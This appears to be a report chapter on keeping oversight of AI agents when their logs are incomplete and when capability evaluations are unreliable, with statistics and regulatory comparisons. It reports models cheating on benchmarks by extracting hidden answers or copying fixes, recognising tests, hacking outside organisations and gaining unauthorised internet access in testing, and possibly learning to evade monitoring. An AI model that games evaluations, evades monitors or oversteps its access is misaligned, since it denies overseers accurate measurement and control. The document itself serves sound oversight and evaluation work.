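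If the time limit expires without an approved extension, operation should stop automatically. Brunswick's licence works this way when technicians miss an air sample, and the 2025 railroad waiver restores normal inspections when defect rates exceed a limit. This kind of default makes the licensee justify continuing, so the regulator doesn't have to notice the overrun, prove that it matters and order a stop while the plant keeps running.

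An automatic stop could force a shutdown during a storm, or tempt staff to sign off a poor repair just before the deadline, as technicians at Tower Air did with five measurements they had not fixed. The rule should therefore specify a safe way to stop and allow a short emergency extension if someone outside the plant approves it. It should also end the temporary measure only when a test shows that the monitor can again perform its lost function.

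## Handling incomplete logs from a deployed AI agent

An AI agent with a faulty log usually keeps working, much as an airliner flies normally with a broken flight recorder. Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. The agent does each of these by making a tool call, a request from the AI model to another program. If the log misses some of the calls, customers still get their replies and refunds, but the company no longer knows everything the agent did.

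### What the log must contain

Whether the company uses the log as an alarm or as evidence, it needs the same items for every step:

| Item | Example | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's email and the agent's standing instructions | Whether the agent was following an instruction, and whose |
| Tool call | A refund of $80 on a named order | What the agent tried to do |
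| Permission | A rule that allows refunds under $100 | Whether a person, a rule or nobody allowed it |
| Result | The payment system accepted the refund | Whether the action took effect |
| Model version | The model and settings in use that day | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Time | When the call started and finished | The order of events |
| Link | An identifier shared by the email, the lookup and the refund | Which request led to the refund |

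Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a log with many of these items in its documentation for Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files and applications. Cowork can export an event for each prompt, model response, tool result and permission decision. Each event has an identifier that links it to the prompt that triggered it.

By default, though, current versions export only metadata, such as the time of a call and the tool involved, and leave out the text of prompts and responses and the details of tool calls. An investigator could learn that the agent ran a command at 10:04 but not what the command was. An administrator can turn on export of the missing content, with some loss of privacy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy among the barriers to monitoring, because logs of an agent's work may contain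 personal data.

Collecting all these items is not enough. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that a record no one reviews "isn't actually a control".

### How logs lose information

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One barrier it identifies is fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure. An agent's model, tools and data may run on different servers, each with its own log, and someone has to combine those logs to see what the agent did. The report collects practitioners' views and does not measure how often logs fail.

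The simplest failure is a dropped event, which happens when a disk fills up, a collector can't keep up, or a connection breaks before the record arrives. Cowork normally sends its events from the user's computer, so the company has to make sure every user's computer can reach its collector.

Other calls are missing because the log doesn't cover the tool. For example, Cowork's monitoring settings don't apply to coding sessions in the same desktop application. An administrator who sees a busy log could easily assume it includes those sessions.

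A log entry can also be incomplete. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024) relays a notice from Microsoft about sign-ins that required a second proof of identity. For 40 days in June and July 2024, the log entries for some of these attempts did not show the final error result, a gap that a check that only counted entries would have missed.

Links between log records break when one service hands work to another and the second service assigns a new identifier. The investigator then has records of a refund and an email but can't connect them. Event numbers can also cause errors because they start again when a Cowork session stops and resumes. An analyst who sorted by number alone would put the events in the wrong order, and one who looked for missing numbers might mistake a restart for lost data.

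Wrong timestamps cause similar confusion. If an email server's clock is three seconds slow, the agent may appear to have sent a customer's details before it looked them up. A log collector that stamps each event on arrival makes delayed events look more recent than they are. Anyone who can edit the log can also falsify the times, so the company should keep a copy that neither the agent nor its users can alter.

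Finally, the company may delete a good record too soon. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. One case from January 2026 was not discovered until August. These were tests, not customer deployments, but such a delay matters when setting any retention period. Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, so a record kept under that policy could have been deleted before anyone looked.

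No accepted test shows whether an agent's log is complete. Participants in the NIST workshops described a lack of standards for monitoring deployed systems, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. The nuclear and emissions rules specify, at least in part, how to check their monitors and what to do when there is a problem.

### Gaps in real systems

At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that upload Microsoft's log data began to malfunction. Microsoft calls these programs "monitoring agents", but they are background software, not AI agents. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for one bug in the log collection service had triggered another bug in these programs.

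Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. About two weeks later it began periodically restarting the programs or their servers, which only partly helped. According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, the restarts made the logs more complete but could delay them. Microsoft could not recover some of the data. *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*, by the security vendor Mitiga, lists possible gaps in sign-in logs until 3 October.

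Microsoft told customers that the fault "only affected the collection of log events" and had not interrupted any service, Business Insider reported. But customers had lost evidence of who signed in, and security products that relied on those records might not have raised alerts. Business Insider found no evidence of cyberattacks stemming from the incident, but the missing logs are one place such evidence would have appeared.

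On 4 July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's documents, sometimes summarised a file without recording in the audit log that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that he was testing a product that depended on the log, and that the gap could occur by chance. Another researcher had reported the fault a year earlier.

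Microsoft rated the fault "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August, and told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. Customers can't make up for missing records they don't know about, so an organisation that had to account for every view of a sensitive file could have kept relying on an incomplete log.

Pistachio describes the log as empty in these cases, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes information missing from the audit events themselves. If the events were there but did not identify the file, a customer would have had to read them to find the fault, because counting them would not have revealed it.

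The third case concerns agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. For Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers created an agent, made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and compared the log with what they had done. Four kinds of change were missing from the log, including changes to who could use the agent and to whether it recorded its conversations.

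Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025. In October it confirmed that all four kinds were appearing, but two were missing again in November. In March 2026 Datadog still found them unreliable, while Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A single successful test after the repair was therefore not enough to show that the logs would stay complete.

These gaps affected records of changes to agents, not records of the agents' own tool calls. But one of the missing entries would have shown that someone had switched off conversation logging, so conversation records could also be missing without any entry to explain why. As a stopgap, Datadog suggested searching sign-in records and general activity logs, which could show who had been working in Copilot Studio at the time but not which settings they had changed.

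A developer may also release an agent knowing that its logs are incomplete. An archived March 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which customers use to retrieve records. Anthropic advised organisations that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work. It offered the event export described above but said this did not replace audit logging.

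The advice was a limit on use, like a tighter operating limit, and it relied on customers to read and follow it. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced session records for Cowork, initially as a beta for enterprise customers. These records excluded sessions run through three other companies' cloud platforms and could not recover earlier activity that had gone unrecorded.

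### What the rules require during an outage

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct logging requirements, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain purposes listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in some products covered by EU safety law. An agent that answers ordinary customer emails would probably not be high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. Other laws can change these periods.

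None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the high-risk regime (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) reproduces the draft wording, which tied these dates to the part of the Act that contains all three articles.

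The articles do not prescribe a response to a logging failure. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act. A company that loses a few routine records could argue that it has no such reason, but the argument would be weaker if the company could no longer see what a hiring system was doing. A lasting defect might also put the provider in breach of Article 12 and oblige it to correct the system.

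NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Its control AU-5, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to respond when audit logging fails. The organisation must alert people it has named, within a time it has set, and take any further actions it has chosen. The failures covered include software errors, faults in capturing events and full storage.

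The organisation sets all the parameters in NIST's control for audit logging failures. STIGViewer's *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* lists NIST's examples of actions beyond sending an alert, which include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and ceasing to generate records. The last two keep the system running but lose evidence. Open Security Architecture notes that NIST also lets an organisation choose to take no action beyond the alert.

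Two optional additions are closer to the nuclear rules. AU-5(4) requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions after failures the organisation has specified, unless an alternate logging capability exists. AU-5(5) requires an alternate logging capability. Open Security Architecture's *AU-15 Alternate Audit Logging Capability*, which lists this second requirement under an older number, includes NIST's comment that the alternate may be short-term and may provide only part of the lost function.

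| Rule | Required when logging fails | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | No specific response | How much loss is acceptable, and for how long |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Suspend the system if its use may present a risk | Whether a missing log is reason enough to think so |
| AU-5 | Alert named people and take the chosen actions | The deadline and the actions, which may be none |
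| AU-5(4) | Shut down or limit the system, unless an alternate log exists | Which failures count |
| AU-5(5) | Provide an alternate log | How much of the original it must cover |

Together, AU-5(4) and AU-5(5) leave a loophole. An organisation could avoid a shutdown by keeping an alternate log that records only the time of each call, although that log would be of little use to an investigator. Neither provision sets a deadline for repairing the main log. An organisation that adopts them should specify in writing, before any failure, what the alternate log must record and how long it may replace the main one.

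### What 2,000 unseen calls could hide

If the customer service agent makes 50,000 tool calls a day and the log misses 4 percent of them, the company has no record of 2,000 calls each day.

The company can know what share of calls is missing from the log only from an independent count. For example, if every call passes through one gateway, the gateway might count 50,000 calls while the log holds 48,000, so 4 percent are missing. If some tools bypass the gateway, the company should treat 4 percent as a minimum, because calls to those tools would be missing from both figures.

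The logged calls offer some evidence about the unseen ones. Suppose staff choose 3,000 logged calls at random, review each one and find no violation of the company's rules. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with this result, they look for the rate p at which a sample of 3,000 would contain no violation only 5 percent of the time:

- (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
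- p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 3,000), or about 0.001

The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate among logged calls is no more than about 0.1 percent. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of calls reviewed. If the unseen calls resemble the logged ones:

- 2,000 × 0.001 = up to about 2 violations a day

This limit applies to the average, so individual days can be worse. If violations occur independently at an average of two a day, about one day in 19 will have five or more. Over a 30-day outage, 60 violations could go unseen.

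A larger review lowers the limit, but the work grows quickly:

| Logged calls reviewed, with no violation | Highest likely rate | Unseen violations per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they catch only 80 percent, 3,000 clean reviews count as only 2,400, and the limit rises to 2.5 a day. Reviewers also can't detect some violations from a single call. For example, looking up a customer's address and sending an email are both normal, but emailing that address to a stranger is a violation. Reviewers therefore need to see the calls around each one in the sample, which is possible only if the links between calls are intact.

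The more serious assumption is that the gaps have nothing to do with what the agent was doing. Suppose the log drops records that are too large. The unseen calls would then include most of the bulk downloads, which are among the calls the company most needs to check. If violations were 20 times as common among the unseen calls as among the logged ones, the limit would be 40 a day instead of two. Without information about why the records are missing, the sample can't rule out that all 2,000 unseen calls were violations.

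Of these gaps, the one from Microsoft's 2024 outage comes closest to being unrelated to the logged activity, because the fault was in the software that uploaded the records. Even so, busy services may have lost more records than quiet ones. In the Copilot gap, however, whether a record was complete depended on what someone had asked Copilot to do, so a company could have reviewed 3,000 complete records and learned almost nothing about the incomplete ones.

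The company can test the assumption that calls are missing at random by comparing the logs with another source, such as the gateway's count of calls by tool and hour. If 4 percent of calls are missing for every tool at every hour, a random fault is more plausible. If one tool accounts for most of the missing calls, the logged calls can't be treated as representative of them.

The company can do better by reconstructing and reviewing a random sample of the unseen calls. If it reviews 300 and finds no violations, the limit is 1 percent, or 20 a day. That is ten times higher than the limit from the logged sample, but it doesn't depend on logged and unseen calls being alike. The sample has to include calls that are hard to reconstruct. If staff replace them with easier ones, the limit again depends on assuming that the calls they reviewed are like the ones they didn't.

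### Comparing four substitutes

The company could reconstruct the calls from records held by the systems that received them, such as the payment processor's list of refunds and the email server's list of messages. Similarly, a truck driver's fuel receipts can help rebuild a missing driving log. If the receiving systems have records of 1,400 of the 2,000 unseen calls, 600 would still be unaccounted for.

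These records come from separate software, so a fault in the agent's log should not affect them. But they usually show only what reached that software. A payment processor, for example, records the amount and time of a refund, but not the email that prompted it or the rule that allowed it. If several agents share one account, the processor's records may not even show which agent requested the refund.

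The owner of a system the agent accesses may also fail to notice anything unusual. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026, at least some of them learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The law firm points out that the party that caused the incident held the main record. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Without the transcripts of those runs, the outside organisations' records might never have led anyone to the cause.

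Restricting the agent to read-only operation limits the harm it can do but doesn't recover the missing log entries. If a tenth of the agent's 50,000 calls change something, blocking them leaves 45,000. The log would still miss about 1,800 of those, but the missed calls could no longer issue refunds or delete orders. They could still expose confidential information, so read-only operation would have done little about the Copilot gap.

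This approach also depends on tools being labeled correctly. A tool described as a "lookup" might mark a message as read or start a process elsewhere. For tools that connect to outside services, Anthropic's Cowork has a cautious default: it exempts a tool from the approval rules for changes only if the connector, the software that links the service to Cowork, labels the tool as read-only. Most custom connectors provide no such labels, so users have to approve all their tools.

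Human approval of irreversible actions can both prevent harm and create a new record. Suppose 1 percent of calls, or 500 a day, are irreversible, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours a day, slightly more than two people can do in eight-hour shifts. The log would miss only about 20 of these calls, but staff must check all 500 because nobody knows in advance which ones it will miss.

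A person who approves hundreds of similar refunds may stop reading them carefully, as a fire watch may lose attention on a quiet shift. The company can test for this by inserting requests that staff should refuse. It should also check whether each refund needs its own approval, because Cowork by default asks for approval of such tools only once per task. Staff decisions must be recorded separately from the agent's logs, or the fault that left those logs incomplete could erase the decisions too.

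Stopping the agent prevents further unseen calls, but it does not recover the records of earlier ones. It may also leave work half done, for example if the agent has issued a refund but not yet cancelled the order, so the company needs a procedure for finishing or reversing open tasks.

| Substitute | Unseen calls per day | Main gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving systems' records | 600 | Recovers evidence of many actions | Reasons and permissions stay missing |
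| Read-only operation | 1,800 | Prevents unwanted changes | The agent can still disclose information |
| Approval of irreversible actions | About 1,980 | Someone can refuse a harmful action | About 17 hours of checking a day |
| Stop | 0 | Ends the exposure | Customers lose the service |

The figures show that approval restores the least monitoring of the three measures that keep the agent running. It may still prevent the most harm, because it covers the actions that the company can't undo.

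The company can also block individual tool calls. In Cowork's automatic approval mode, a classifier (a program that sorts requests into allowed and blocked) checks certain tool calls. If the classifier can't run or gives no usable result, Cowork denies the call. A company could apply the same rule to logging, so that the agent's software makes a call only after confirming that a record of it has been written. A brief log failure would then delay a few refunds instead of leaving them unrecorded. A long failure would stop the agent altogether, so this rule suits payments and deletions better than routine lookups.

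If all 2,000 missing calls involve one tool, the company should disable that tool and let the rest of the agent continue. If the loss is spread evenly and the agent's work is low-risk, the company could keep the agent running while technicians repair the logging, using records from the systems that receive its calls and requiring approval for irreversible actions. The company should stop the agent if the gaps may depend on the agent's behaviour and an unseen call could do serious harm, because neither the sample nor the other records would then put a reliable limit on the risk.

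Whatever it chooses, the company should immediately copy the relevant records from the receiving systems, before those systems delete them. It should also mark the start and end of the gap in the main log, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake missing entries for inactivity.

Before testing the repair, staff should restart any sessions that were open during it, since Cowork, for example, loads its monitoring settings only when a session starts. They can then make a known set of harmless calls with every tool and check that each one appears in the log with the right content, time and links. They should repeat the test over the following weeks, because Datadog's entries went missing again within about a month of a successful check.

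## Handling unreliable evaluation tools for AI agents

A complete log shows what an agent has done, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to know what the model could do. Developers rely on evaluation tools to find this out, and a fault in these tools can go unnoticed until after the release.

These tools mainly fail in five ways:

| Fault | How it shows | Effect on the score |
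|---|---|---|
| The tasks are too easy | Scores crowd together near the top, and error ranges widen | Hides how capable the best models are |
| The grader is wrong | Every model fails the same tasks, or reviewers disagree with the grades | Too low if it rejects correct work, too high if it accepts bad work |
| Test material leaked into training | A model recalls details that nobody gave it | Too high |
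| The model exploits the scoring | Records of the test show a shortcut in place of the work | Depends on how testers score the shortcut |
| The model recognises the test | Behaviour in use differs from behaviour in the test | Could be too high or too low |

How much an error matters depends on what the developer wants to prove. A grader that rejects correct work lowers a model's score, which hurts a company advertising a coding model but helps one that must show its model is below a danger threshold.

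Test recognition is especially hard to measure. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or show less ability than it has. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. These signs give only a minimum for how often a model recognises tests, because it may do so without showing it.

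### Broken graders and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI chose the problems from 1,699 candidates after three experts reviewed each candidate.

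Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

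In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix using any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 found hard. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, and a model that solved every sound problem would score 83.6 percent, which is close to what the best model had already scored. The audit was also much better at finding graders that were too strict than ones that were too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed a problem with a lenient grader, so OpenAI would not have reviewed it.

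OpenAI also found that answers had leaked. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Strict graders lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so the total can look believable even when both faults are present.

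In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, having found fewer and milder cases of leaked answers in it. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken.

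The best models passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 percent. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 passes must have come from broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of the tests were too lenient. In 9.4 percent of all tasks, incomplete tests were the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1 percent for the AI agents. Other passes may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

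The replacement benchmark failed partly because it shared a weakness with the original, just as Brunswick's air samples share one with its radioactivity monitor. Both benchmarks took their tests from the histories of software projects. Programmers had written each test to check one specific change, not to grade every possible fix.

### Tasks that have become too short

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can work by itself.

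METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

- chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was easy to exploit or the scoring program had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For the model Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the top of the error range from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

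The enlarged suite did not solve the problem for long. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In a March note, METR (2026) added that none of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. On 8 May, METR warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

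For example, if a suite has ten tasks of 30 hours each and k is 1, the curve predicts that a model with a horizon of 71 hours will complete about seven tasks and a model with a horizon of 270 hours about nine. A difference of two tasks therefore corresponds to an almost fourfold difference in horizon. A model that completed all ten could have any horizon above 270 hours.

METR's long-term trend in time horizons is more dependable than its figure for any one model. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could change a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 26 models and concludes that the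 scale is also uneven, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score. The researchers judged none of the models' designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier. Human scoring avoids some faults of automatic graders, but it is slower and depends on the scorers' judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

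### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the older suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

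METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the results in two other ways. Suppose an approval depends on showing that the model's horizon is below 40 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent range | Below 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes, but the range reaches the limit |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No, though the range includes lower values |
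| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | No |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, and only the scoring of cheating differs. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at a set of long tasks. It honestly completes 20, honestly fails 20 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 33 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if testers exclude those attempts, and 67 percent if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent, so whether it is shorter or longer than these tasks depends only on the scoring rule.

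Counting cheating as failure measures how much the model achieved within the rules. This is sensible when a developer wants credit for its model's ability, but lenient when the developer has to show that ability is low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without it.

Leaving out the attempts treats them as missing data, so the result is accurate only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. A company makes the same assumption when it uses logged calls to judge unlogged ones. For Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

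If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. This would be hard to defend for a threshold on research ability, but would make more sense for a threshold on the ability to break out of restrictions, because finding an exploit is part of that ability.

A test by the software company Cursor suggests that the standard rule can be far wrong. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor examined successful SWE-bench Pro attempts by Opus 4.8 Max. In 63 percent of them, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

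Counting the retrieved fixes as failures would have lowered the original score to 32 percent. Excluding those attempts would have given a score of about 71 percent, close to the score on the repaired test, assuming the model retrieved no fixes in its failed attempts. One model on one benchmark does not establish a general rule, but the result shows that a model can cheat on many tasks it could solve without cheating.

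### Choosing the least favourable defensible value

A regulator considering Sol's approval would need more than the 11.3-hour estimate. It could ask the developer for:

- the results under each scoring rule, with their error ranges;
- evidence that testers chose the main rule before seeing the results;
- the number of cheating attempts on each task, with records that an outside reviewer can read;
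- a new run after closing the loopholes and making the instructions clearer;
- longer tasks, with measured human times;
- other evidence that does not depend on the same suite.

The new run is the most useful of these because it replaces an argument about scoring with a measurement. METR believes prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the testers should report any changes to them. The run alone still would not settle questions about a 40-hour limit, because the longest task in the suite was under 30 hours and any statement about 40-hour tasks was an extrapolation.

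Until better results arrive, regulators usually choose the least favourable reasonably defensible value. The NRC's rule on unexplained pump readings works the same way. A developer allowed to choose among the scoring rules would have a reason to pick the one that led to approval. Using the least favourable value also gives the developer a reason to repair the test, since only better evidence will improve the result.

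If the threshold concerns research ability, the least favourable defensible estimate for Sol is 71 hours, and the model fails. It would also fail under METR's standard rule if the regulator required the whole error range to be below the limit, because that range reaches 40 hours. To fail the model, the regulator only has to conclude that the developer has not shown Sol's true horizon to be below 40 hours, not that the horizon is 71 hours.

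This caution can lead to the wrong answer. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. If METR was right, strictly applying a 40-hour limit to the 71-hour estimate would have held back a fairly ordinary model. The regulator could accept METR's reasoning, but would have to check those benchmarks for the same faults and explain why the trend should apply to this model.

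### Flight simulators with faulty parts

Airlines train and test pilots in flight simulators, so a simulator is also an evaluation tool. When part of a simulator fails, the US rule normally lets the airline keep using the device for tasks that don't require that part. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation with missing, malfunctioning, or inoperative components*, 14 CFR 60.25, forbids anyone to knowingly use a simulator to meet a training or testing requirement for a manoeuvre if a part required for that manoeuvre is missing or faulty. It also forbids misrepresenting what the simulator can do.

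If a flight simulator's weather radar fails, crews can no longer use the simulator to meet a requirement to practise avoiding storms by radar, but they can still use it to practise an engine failure during take-off. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) allows 30 calendar days to repair or replace the part, unless the FAA's simulator programme manager requires or authorises something else. Users must be able to see a list of current faults in or beside the simulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Logging FSTD discrepancies* requires an instructor who discovers a fault to record it at the end of the session.

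The same approach would suit many faults in AI evaluations. A developer could keep using METR's older suite to show that a model completes one-hour tasks, but not to show that its horizon is below 40 hours. If auditors found broken graders in a coding benchmark, the developer would withdraw the claims that depended on it and keep those based on other tests. Anyone publishing a score would list the test's known faults beside it, much as METR put its 16-hour warning beside its results.

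The comparison is limited because a tester may not know which results a hidden loophole has affected, whereas a technician can usually tell which manoeuvres need the radar. If a model recognises tests in general, the fault could affect every result and leave no part of the suite safe to use.

An evaluation suite is also harder to repair than a simulator. METR's revised suite appeared 196 days after its warning, more than six times the simulator deadline. In January METR had estimated that horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate they would have nearly tripled while it prepared the revision. Unlike a repaired simulator, which works until something else breaks, a suite that was long enough for the models of May could be too short by November because models had improved.

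### Comparing the substitutes

Evaluators can substitute several kinds of evidence for a faulty test, provided they don't all share a fault. Suppose each of three tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If all three fail whenever the model detects that it is being tested, the chance could still be close to 20 percent. Two benchmarks based on the histories of public software projects would probably share faults, so together they would provide little more evidence than one.

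Records of real work add useful evidence because they don't come from a test suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. By comparison, a model with an 11-hour horizon should complete more than half of METR's four-to-eight-hour tasks. Real work is harder partly because it depends on context and judgement that METR's self-contained tasks leave out.

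The field figures could therefore be a better guide to how much the agents help researchers. They are weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since poor tools or instructions may have caused an agent to fail. They also vary widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

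Outside evaluators can reduce the developer's influence over the result, but they depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the Sol evaluation. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

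With more access, evaluators can look beyond test scores. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the company's benchmark index grew about 1.9 times as fast as before, while staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These figures measure different things, and a regulator's impression of the pace could depend heavily on which one it saw.

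METR's access in that investigation also came with limits on what it could publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check that evidence. A regulator could solve this by reading the full version in confidence.

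Another option is staged release, in which the developer gives the model to a small group, watches how it behaves, and widens access if nothing serious happens. This tests the model under real conditions, but a small trial can easily miss rare events. As with the log reviews, 3,000 clean results would still be consistent with a violation rate of about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 violations a day for a model that does a million tasks daily.

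The developer also needs reliable logs and a way to withdraw the model. A trial with few or no reported incidents can be misleading, just as Oconee's silent leak alarm was. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of misbehaviour by Sol, because this was evidence that OpenAI's monitoring worked. If a later model showed far fewer incidents, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

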